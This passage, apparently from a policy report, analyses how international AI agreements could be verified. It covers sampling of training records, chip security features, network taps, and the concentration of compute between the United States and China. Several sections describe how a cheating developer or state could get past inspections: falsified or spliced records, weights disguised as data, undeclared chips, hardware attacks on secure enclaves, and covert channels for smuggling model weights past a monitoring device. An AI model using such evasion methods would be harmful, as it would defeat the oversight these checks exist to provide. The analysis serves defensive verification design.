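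### Domestic auditors and foreign inspectors

A company that admits an auditor approved by its own government risks having its secrets leaked to a competitor. Its government risks little, because the findings stay in the country, whereas a foreign inspector may pass them to a rival. Consent to a domestic auditor is therefore weak evidence that either the company or its government would accept a foreign inspector.

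Even domestic auditing of chip exports is at an early stage in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the country's export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still be too little. They suggest accrediting private auditors, but no system for doing so exists yet.

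Data centers outside the United States that the bureau has approved as "validated end users" already accept some American monitoring in return for chips. They must keep an inventory and report twice a year. This resembles the trade rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which made membership worth the inspections. But the United States monitors the buyers without being monitored in return, and the buyers agree because they want the chips. Their agreement doesn't show what they would accept from a country that had nothing to sell them.

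The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, is limited evidence that states would accept such checks under a treaty. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Because the bill covers only exports, the vote shows that these legislators want to know where American chips are in other countries, not that they would let China locate chips in Virginia or Texas. Nvidia's location software is also limited evidence of acceptance, because customers choose whether to use it and Nvidia owns the servers that measure the signal delay. A treaty would make the checks mandatory and might give another government the results.

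Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep AI data centers away from secret military equipment, so that a later inspection would expose less. The United States could also ask for a national security exclusion like the one in its Additional Protocol, but that exclusion would do more harm in an AI agreement. American data centers would be among the sites other members most wanted to check, and the exclusion could cover the projects the agreement was meant to limit.

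## Checking AI workloads without exposing models or code

An inspector who reads a developer's training records can find out what its chips computed, but also learns how the developer built its model. Researchers have therefore proposed letting a sealed computer examine the records and report only whether they show compliance. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would raise the chance of detecting a violation while giving a rival less to exploit, which could make a deal possible where ordinary inspections would not.

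### One check, step by step

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presents an early design for such a check. Suppose an agreement bans training on certain data about dangerous viruses, and a company trains a large model. During training, the company regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, and these divide the run into 10,000 segments. The company also keeps the training data in the order it was used, along with the settings, including the number that fixed the random choices.

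The company then computes a hash of each record. A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula produces from the record. If anyone changes the record, the hash no longer matches, but nobody can reconstruct the record from its hash. The company gives the hashes to the inspector, which commits it to one version of its records without showing them.

The chips provide separate evidence. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in software) pauses the work and stores a hash of the weights in the chip's memory. The company must produce records that explain every snapshot.

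The inspector picks segments at random only after the company has committed. The company takes the records for those segments to a small cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the records match the hashes, loads the checkpoint from the start of a segment, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. It also searches the data for banned material. The inspector learns only whether the records passed.

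If the inspector picks 300 of the 10,000 segments, the cluster repeats 3 percent of the training. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run.

*OVIG* (2026) describes a similar method for commercial use. A provider that trains a model for a customer commits to its records, a committee re-runs random parts of the training, and the provider gets paid only if every part passes. A government with its own hackers and chip engineers is a much stronger opponent than a provider that might lose a fee.

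### How many segments to check

If a share p of the segments breaks the rule and the inspector draws n of them, the chance of drawing at least one bad segment is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 percent and n at 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The formula assumes far more segments than draws. When that is true, the total number of segments hardly matters, so 300 draws work about as well for a million segments as for 10,000.

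| Share of segments that break the rule | Chance that 300 draws include one | Draws needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

Drawing a bad segment helps only if the cluster's tests detect it. If they miss half of the bad segments, the 95 percent chance of detection falls to 78 percent.

Undeclared hardware reduces the chance of detection more. If 100 of the 10,000 segments break the rule and the company runs 90 of them on chips that the inspector does not know about, the declared records contain only ten bad segments. A sample of 300 then has about a 26 percent chance of including at least one. If the company moves all 100 to undeclared chips, the chance is zero however many segments the inspector draws.

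Inspectors therefore also have to sample the chips. Shavit considers an owner of 100,000 H100s who uses 314 of them for a year to add about 10²⁵ operations to a model that has already reached its limit. If each chip stores a snapshot every ten days on average, inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of finding one of the 314 within a month after the run ends.

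Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year to catch a run of this size anywhere in the world, assuming there are 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The same method would take about 470 inspectors for the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted, if those chips were as fast as Shavit assumed. A limit ten times higher would require a tenth as many inspectors. A chip missing from the registry would still have no chance of being selected.

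### How a cheating developer could pass

Many chips already in use lack the security features needed for reliable logging. Some owners use AI chips for other work, such as climate models, and Shavit knows of no simple way to tell this work from training. He concludes that some chips would have to be exempt, so the check would cover only the chips that owners let inspectors monitor.

A developer could also falsify records, for example by reporting one long banned run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. The rules can prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that the inspector can reproduce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler trick, in which the training program contains the desired weights, disguised as data, and copies them into the model. The cluster would then get the expected result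 without any real training.

A developer could also join the records of two different training runs. Only the segment at the join would then be false, and 300 random draws from 10,000 segments have a 3 percent chance of including it. Testing every segment with little compute works better here than testing a few thoroughly. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) offers one such test. Models tend to memorize most strongly the data they were trained on most recently, so a checkpoint should show the strongest memorization of the segment just before it. The test can also reveal that a developer skipped part of the data it reported. But it relies on an observed pattern, and nobody has proved that a developer could not imitate that pattern. Researchers have already found ways to defeat the original method that Shavit's design builds on.

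### Results that do not match exactly

Even an honest developer may fail the check, because tiny differences in how chips round numbers make identical runs produce slightly different results, so the cluster must accept results within some tolerance. If an honest segment has a 0.1 percent chance of falling outside that tolerance, a sample of 300 segments has a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. A looser tolerance would prevent this but make changes easier to hide. Coe and Vaynman's model has no false alarms, so a real agreement would also need a way to settle disputed results.

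Software that repeats calculations exactly would make AI workloads easier to check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek released such software for large models in April 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed. Exact repetition still requires the same type of chip and a full record of how the developer divided up the work.

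### What the verdict can reveal

A single pass-or-fail result reveals very little, but many results together can reveal much more. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one item among a million, so an inspector who could invent new tests might learn how many layers a model has or which data it used. One verdict for all 300 segments would reveal less than 300 separate verdicts, but it would not show which segment had failed.

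The company could ask to see the tests first, which would protect its secrets but also let it design its records to pass. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some tests, keeping others secret, and limiting how much information any test can send out.

The company also has to trust the cluster to keep no copy of the records, and the inspector has to trust it to actually run the tests. In Baker and colleagues' arrangement, the inspector's side supplies and operates the machines, while the company's side controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches everyone who leaves. Harack and colleagues consider putting such a data center in a neutral country. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data center "a tall order".

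### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions: whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether its known data centers did anything else, and whether it has hidden ones. Re-running training records helps mainly with the first question, and a developer that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors' checks are weakest.

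Their study, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six layers, each meant to answer all four questions.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness and cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Early versions exist; replacing insecure chips could cost over $100 billion | The owner controls the chips and can attack them |
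| Network taps | Devices record data that moves between chips | Mostly designs; the strongest need new hardware next to the chips | They may miss work inside a server and cannot read encrypted data |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power and heat readings show how hard chips work, and a trusted cluster re-runs samples | Can fit existing chips, but may need one sensor per chip | Readings are imprecise |
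| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Cheap and nearly ready | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees | Cheap and nearly ready | Employees may lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

Independent layers help because a cheater has to defeat all of them. Suppose each of six layers has a 50 percent chance of missing a violation. If the layers fail independently, all six will miss it only 1.6 percent of the time, but if one trick defeats them all, the chance remains 50 percent.

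The six layers are only partly independent. Whistleblowers, interviews and much intelligence work depend on how many people know about a violation, so a small, closely watched team would weaken all three. Large AI projects have involved many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, for example, lists 287 contributors. But Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over more of the work, which would leave fewer potential informants. The technical layers also share a weak point if the cluster that checks a developer's work uses chips from the same manufacturer as the developer's chips.

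### Security features on chips

The two most important features on the chips themselves are secure boot and confidential computing. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could include the program that stores snapshots. Confidential computing lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result, so that in theory even the machine's owner can't read the data or change the result. Nvidia's recent AI chips have a version of it. Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

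The designers of these features mostly wanted to protect customers from hackers and dishonest cloud companies, but in a treaty, the likely attacker owns the chip and can take it apart. A graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, and Intel reported 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys that are supposed to prove the machine is secure.

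A manufacturer cannot repair a flaw in its physical design after selling the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also note that security can improve, citing iPhones, which have become much harder to break into since the early 2010s.

### Devices outside the chips

External devices are easier to replace and can use simpler parts. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that might destroy the chip if someone opened it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or block banned work. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could be ready in under two years and fit existing chips. Research on FlexHEGs received only $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about the price of 140 H100s.

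If a device can block AI workloads, a rival that gained control of it could shut down another country's data centers. Some designs would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

Network taps copy data as it moves. Taps closer to the chips can reveal more, but connections between chips carry around a terabyte a second, enough to fill an ordinary hard drive almost at once, so taps there would have to record random samples. To add them, engineers would also have to redesign some of the most advanced parts of the machines.

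Cankaya and colleagues propose watching only the connections between a data center and the outside world. Their device would hash everything that enters or leaves. The inspector would receive the hashes and could later ask the company to produce some of the data for a trusted cluster to check. A simple glass component would split the light in the fibre that carries the hashes, so the company could see exactly what the inspector received. Both sides would contribute to any random numbers the device needed, so neither could use them to send a hidden message. As a result, the two sides would not have to agree on a processor they both trust.

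The device would still let some information through. If a model's answers do not repeat exactly, the small differences could carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, someone could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a data center with 200,000 chips in less than three days. The device also cannot stop secret computing inside the building, so it offers little protection when the result is small, such as a short piece of code. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, but as of June 2026 nobody had tested the full design.

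Power sensors are simpler but less precise. If readings from a data center with 100,000 chips are accurate to within 5 percent, up to 5,000 chips could do banned work unnoticed. If those chips were H100s working at the full speed Shavit assumes, they would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days.

### The precedent of nuclear warheads

New START's inspectors only counted covered warheads. A radiation detector could confirm that an object contains plutonium, but the full reading would also reveal details of the warhead's design. Since the 1990s, arms controllers have tried to build a device that reports only yes or no. This device, called an information barrier, sits between the detector and the inspector. It compares the reading with agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and turns on a green or red light. Managed access in chemical plants follows the same principle when it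 limits a sample's analysis to listed chemicals.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed prototypes between 1996 and 2002 of a device that checks a warhead while keeping the reading secret, and Britain and Norway later built one together. No treaty has used such a device to confirm a warhead. The main difficulty was trust in the device. The host fears that it will store or transmit the secret reading, while the inspector fears that the host has added a hidden switch that makes it pass a fake warhead. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the host will not let the inspector take the device away to examine it.

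One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Another is to use parts that are too simple or too old to hide much. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a detector built around a processor that was designed in the 1970s, long before anyone could have planned to sabotage such an inspection.

A cluster that checks AI workloads cannot use a processor that old, because it has to repeat part of a huge calculation on modern chips with billions of components. The questions it is used to answer are also harder than whether an object contains plutonium. But digital records have an advantage over warheads, because two clusters with chips from different suppliers can run the same calculation, and their answers may differ if one cluster contains a hidden switch.

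### Whether the tools could withstand a state

The people who design these tools have the strongest doubts about them. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that current chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced governments. Commercial security usually assumes that the chip's designer, its manufacturer or the cloud company is honest, but a government could order all of them to cooperate. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 review that found no single way of checking how a chip was made gives enough assurance against such a government.

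Supporters reply that verification can deter cheating without being perfect, as in the worked example based on Coe and Vaynman's model. Shavit adds that a developer must commit to its records before it knows all the tests, much as the IAEA keeps some of its methods secret. A government might not risk a violation that a later test could expose. These arguments, like Harack and colleagues' view that five years of serious work could be enough, are reasons to build prototypes and try to break them, but not evidence that a complete system would work against a state.

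The replies are also stronger on detection than on secrecy. Each added layer helps the inspector because it may catch a violation that the others miss. But it also exposes the inspected state to another possible leak of its model weights, which the other layers could not reverse. If each of the three technical layers had a 2 percent chance of leaking a model, using all three would raise the chance of a leak to almost 6 percent.

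## Whether the concentration of AI compute makes a small agreement enough

Until tools can check compliance without exposing secrets, an AI agreement will need inspections that few governments are likely to accept. Those few governments may be enough if they control most of the compute. The Partial Test Ban Treaty bound three states at first, but those three had carried out almost all atmospheric tests.

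Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that a small agreement could be enough because the supply chain for AI compute is so concentrated. Many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He expected training to become so expensive that regulators could concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest companies. He thought that by 2030 one training run might need tens of millions of H100s and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Scher and Thiergart add that centralising compute reduces the number of governments that must take part. An agreement among those few could require a great deal of its members and still cover most frontier training.

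Belfield says the argument would weaken if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved a lot, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

### Where the chips are, who owns them and who makes them

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15 percent. The data cover only about 10 to 20 percent of the world total, according to *US vs China*, a website that uses them. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little reliable information comes out of China.

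Newer estimates use customs records and data on Chinese production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising. Epoch AI's yearly figures, as reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, put it at 60 to 63 percent for 2022–2024, 72 percent for 2025 and 78 percent for the first half of 2026.

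Companies can own chips located in other countries. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Date |
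|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location | About 75% | About 15% | March 2025 |
| AI compute supplied since 2022, by destination | 72% | About 10% | June 2026 |
| AI compute, by owner | At least 71% | Just over 5% | End of 2025 |

Knowing who owns a chip does not show who uses it either, since most frontier developers rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that the chips China had bought, smuggled, made or rented abroad by April 2026 were equivalent to 2.8 million H100s. That is 14 percent of the world total, which Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at roughly 20 million. ChinaTalk is confident in its estimate only to within a factor of ten.

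Manufacturing is more concentrated than location or ownership. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced factories need to print the finest circuits, as MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* shows. Nvidia's position is the least secure of the three. Shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

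China has its own supply chain, but it is far behind. Huawei designs AI chips, and SMIC makes them without ASML's best machines. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an American think tank's estimate that about 26 percent of SMIC's advanced chips work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep an AI chip from sitting idle. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The Chinese company CXMT has begun to make a recent type of this memory on a small scale, so the shortage may ease.

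### How much compute one, two, five and ten states would cover

The United States alone would cover 72 percent of the compute supplied since 2022, and the United States and China together would cover 82 percent. Epoch AI's headline figures do not divide the remaining 18 percent among the other countries, so the coverage of five or ten states can only be estimated within limits.

| Members | Lowest | Illustration | Highest |
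|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| United States and China | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Five largest | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Ten largest | 87% | 98% | 100% |

The lowest figures assume that 31 other countries share the 18 percent equally. Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta* reports that a University of Oxford study found AI data centers in 33 countries, which leaves 31 besides the two largest. The highest figures assume that three countries hold the whole 18 percent. In the illustration, the third-largest country has 4.5 percent, and each country after it has three quarters as much as the one before.

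On any of these assumptions, two members cover most of the compute and later members add less and less. The Japanese bank MUFG, in *The AI Weekly* (2026), puts the European Union's share below 5 percent, so its 27 governments would together add less than five percentage points.

A small share can still be a lot of compute. Eighteen percent of 20 million H100s is 3.6 million, three times what ChinaTalk estimates the American developer Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Those chips are spread among many owners in many countries, and most are used for other work. But a country with 1 percent of the world total would have 200,000 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold for regulating frontier models, in about two weeks.

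The share of compute that an agreement covers can also be a poor guide to which states it needs. An agreement among every state except China would cover 90 percent of the compute, more than one between the United States and China. Yet the agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier training, judging by a chart that Dror Poleg made from Epoch AI's database of notable models. Other countries mostly use their chips for other purposes. For a limit on frontier training, China's membership therefore matters more than that of all these other countries combined, at least while they do not try to train frontier models themselves.

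### Falling compute requirements

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations because models trained with that much compute can do something dangerous. About 96,000 H100s could complete such a run in 30 days. If the compute needed for the same capability fell by two-thirds each year, 32,000 chips would be enough after one year, 11,000 after two and 1,200 after four. Satellites would probably miss a site that small. If the requirement halved each year instead, a developer would still need 6,000 chips after four years.

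There are signs that small models can catch up with much larger ones, though the pace is uncertain. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. This evidence is limited because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train, and the benchmarks do not measure everything a large model can do.

Algorithmic progress shortens the time a small agreement stays effective, though it does not defeat the agreement at the start, when only a few countries have enough chips for a banned training run. The members could lower the limit every year to keep up, but more countries would then have enough chips to exceed it. The Oxford study found compute suitable for training in 24 countries. The members could also restrict their own research on algorithms, but they could not stop researchers elsewhere.

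How much this matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If the members only want to stay ahead of outsiders, better algorithms may help both groups equally. If the members want nobody to have a particular capability, delaying an outsider by four years helps little unless they use that time to prepare.

### Openly released models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run it without training anything. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models. Moonshot AI, for example, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights soon afterwards.

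The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about 6.5 months (reported in *United States vs China*, Heffernan 2026). The institute calculated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would normally give a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The gap differs by skill. A joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks.

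Given these numbers, an agreement limited to the United States and its allies would fail. If the trend held, a capability that members kept from the public would become available from China about half a year after they first developed it. An agreement that included China but restricted only training would also fail, because a member could still publish its most capable permitted models for outsiders to build on.

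An agreement that included China and covered the release of weights would work better, because it would bind most developers able to publish a frontier model. It could not recall models already public when it began, so its members would have to assume that everyone has those models' abilities. Outsiders could also keep improving those models with whatever compute they have.

### Chips beyond the members' reach

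The Gulf states are building large data centers, but some published figures overstate how much computing capacity exists there. Voronoi (2025) ranks the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with the equivalent of more than 23 million H100s. That is more than the world had in May 2026, so the ranking probably includes unbuilt sites. Epoch AI suggested in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

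So far, new compute has become more concentrated in the United States. But world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a country whose share fell by half in a year would still end the year with 65 percent more compute. A small agreement can therefore cover a growing share of the world's chips while the number of chips outside it also grows.

Chinese production would matter most if China stayed out of the agreement or left it. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to market data in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Chip counts overstate China's strength, because China has received 18 percent of the world's AI chips since 2022 but less than 10 percent of the compute. Even so, China is the only rival that could keep making AI chips if the United States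 cut it off.

Smuggling is better evidence of how an agreement might leak. Epoch AI estimates that, despite American legal restrictions on the trade, smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

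A company can also use foreign chips without moving them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad, and a third of the compute they could use to train frontier models. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require a licence to supply chips to foreign data centers that give Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, so Chinese companies could still rent chips there. It also exempts computers used only to recommend content, such as videos, and ChinaTalk warns that regulators could read this exemption too broadly.

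None of these channels defeats a small agreement yet, because new advanced chips still come from a few companies that the members could regulate, directly or through allied governments. But a small agreement without rules on exports and rentals would soon fail, since a company could move its banned work to a country that had not joined. With such rules, diffusion still shortens the agreement's life, but how much depends on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the American rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

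### Training across several countries

Developers normally prefer to train in a few large data centers, but Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to give a cheating developer reason to spread the work over many small ones. Suppose the developer used 100,000 H100s at 20 sites of 5,000 chips, with two sites in each of ten countries. Each country would host 10,000 of the chips, or 0.05 percent of the world's compute, so a calculation based on national shares would leave out all ten.

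Distributed training splits one run across several sites. Inspectors could look for sites in member states without wider membership, but the members would need other governments' help with sites elsewhere. States with little compute therefore matter more than their shares suggest. Distributed training does not defeat a small agreement today, partly because running one job across distant sites is harder and a registry could reveal that so many chips were missing. It could do more damage as the number of chips needed for a run falls. A run that needed 1,200 chips could fit into 12 shipping containers with 100 H100s each.

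### An agreement between the two main rivals

Better algorithms, open models, smuggling and distributed training all limit how long a small agreement would last. The rivalry between the United States and China could prevent one from starting. The concentration of compute makes both countries indispensable to a small agreement, and Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that agreement is hardest where a rival could exploit what it learned through verification.

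Even a chip registry, one of the less intrusive methods, could give the United States information to use against China. ChinaTalk says the size of China's compute is impossible to know precisely and urges the American government to find ways to monitor it. A full Chinese declaration would give Washington that number, along with the locations of smuggled chips and the names of the companies that hold them. Washington could then see where its export controls were failing and tighten them. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, so disclosing this information could do China considerable harm.

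China has also been reducing its dependence on American technology. Heffernan cites Reuters reporting that regulators have told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Location checks built into Nvidia's chips would therefore miss a growing part of China's compute. China would have to put similar checks on Huawei's chips, and the United States would have to trust them.

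The terms would also be hard to agree on. A freeze at current levels would preserve an American advantage of about seven to one, much as the 1964 missile freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind. Equal limits would require the United States to give up most of its lead. Scher and Thiergart mention an alternative in which export controls and strong security around model weights keep frontier AI in the United States, where domestic law can govern it, so that no international agreement is needed for a while. American companies would not have to admit foreign inspectors. An American lead of only 6.5 months and the popularity of Chinese open models make this alternative hard to rely on.

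Adding members would not solve the problem, because American and Chinese inspectors could still learn just as much about each other's countries. Third countries could ease it slightly by providing neutral sites or staff, if both rivals trusted them.

### What other states still supply

A treaty between the United States and China would depend on companies outside both countries, including ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, and the South Korean companies that make much of the world's high-bandwidth memory. A chip registry would have to begin in Taiwan's factories, but Taiwan could not easily join as an equal member because China claims the island and most governments do not recognise it as a state.

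The new American rule already relies on foreign companies. It closed a loophole that had let chip factories clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence, and the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun to hold back shipments to some Chinese customers. The governments of Taiwan and South Korea could make such cooperation easier or harder. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026) describes Pax Silica, an American initiative that coordinates allies' policies on chips and critical minerals. China would probably not accept an arms agreement run through a group designed partly to compete with it.

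Other countries assemble equipment and provide land and power. Mexico accounts for roughly a quarter of American imports of AI-related goods, according to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*. But a factory on a country's soil may belong to a foreign company. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements. Swiss companies are linked to nine of them, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnam hosts four, while Vietnamese companies are linked to one. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a company's link to an element nor the element's location proves that a government is in control.

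Hosting data centers gives some small countries more influence than their share of compute would suggest. About 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. Chinese companies would lose most of that compute and have to replace it elsewhere if Malaysia refused to host their work, while members of an agreement would have to rely on export controls if Malaysia welcomed it. Malaysia could therefore affect the agreement's success more than several members with larger shares of compute, even without joining.

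Belfield proposes using access to chips to persuade such countries to join. His Secure Chips Agreement would let states import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. This resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on trade with non-members. The incentive would work best while a few countries control production and buyers have no good alternative, so it would weaken if Huawei could offer one.

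### The case against rules made by a few

Governments have objected before to rules written by states that already had a technology, as India did over the test ban treaty and Brazil over the Additional Protocol. An AI agreement among a few states would invite the same objection if it let members keep their most capable models but stopped everyone else from building equivalents.

The American chip rule of November 2026 is already unequal in this way. It requires a licence for every shipment of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments each month. A Brazilian company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in Brazil can import without one, under a rule that Brazil's government and the other four did not vote on.

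States without compute also have an interest in safety. A dangerous model could harm people anywhere, including in countries that had no say in the limits on its training or in how much risk was acceptable. Scher and Thiergart accept that effective coordination against catastrophic risks has to be global and broad, even though they see an advantage in having fewer governments whose participation is crucial.

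Supporters of a small agreement can reply that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not, and that a quick agreement may protect outsiders better than a fair one that never takes effect. This reply is convincing if the members restrict only themselves. India objected to a ban on its own testing, and the three original parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty could stop their atmospheric tests without anyone else joining. But once the members impose conditions on chip sales, they are making rules for others, who can reasonably ask for a vote or something in return.

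Bernauer and colleagues' data suggest that assistance attracts members, and Belfield's proposed agency would share research and access to AI as well as monitor compliance. If the United States and China set aside 1 percent of their compute for other countries, that would be about 164,000 H100s. Giving those countries the chips would create new sites for inspectors to check. Remote access would avoid that, but the United States and China could then watch the work and switch it off.

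## Breadth and depth in existing and proposed AI agreements

Governments have endorsed several agreements on AI, most of them broad and voluntary, but none lets one state check what another is doing. The only binding treaty is not yet in force and has no inspectors. The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep humans involved in military decisions. Researchers and some company leaders have proposed deeper agreements, which need different amounts of verification because they target different dangers.

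### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories as of October 2026: the EU and 20 states, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. China has not signed. Only the EU has ratified the convention, in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe states, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*. It therefore needs four more, and at least three of those must come from member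 states because the EU is not one.

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes how the treaty's negotiators openly debated breadth against depth. The European Commission and many EU governments, including Germany and France, preferred a modest text with many members to an ambitious one with few. They gave up little, because the EU's AI Act already bound them to stricter rules. The United States, backed by Britain, Canada and Japan, also wanted flexibility, especially over private companies, because Congress had not settled its own approach. Civil society groups warned that the treaty could become a mere declaration of principles.

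The convention exempts national security, so it would not cover a company training a secret model for an army. It also lets each member decide how to deal with companies. Norway will apply the convention's duties to them directly, the EU will rely on the AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". Members must report to a conference of the parties, which Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, describes as neither a court nor a sanctioning body.

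These easy terms have not yet produced wide participation. Portfolio reports international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's view that governments already improve their reputations by signing. Ratification may require a parliamentary vote and new laws, and it would also start the conference, which could gradually develop stricter expectations. Two years is a short time for a treaty, but the delay shows that leaving out inspectors does not guarantee quick ratification.

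The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* is more pessimistic, suggesting that UN efforts may not lead to a binding treaty at all. It compares them to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. But that treaty requires nuclear powers to disarm, whereas the Council of Europe's AI convention lets its members continue most of what they do, and the leading AI power has at least signed it.

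### Summit declarations and military AI

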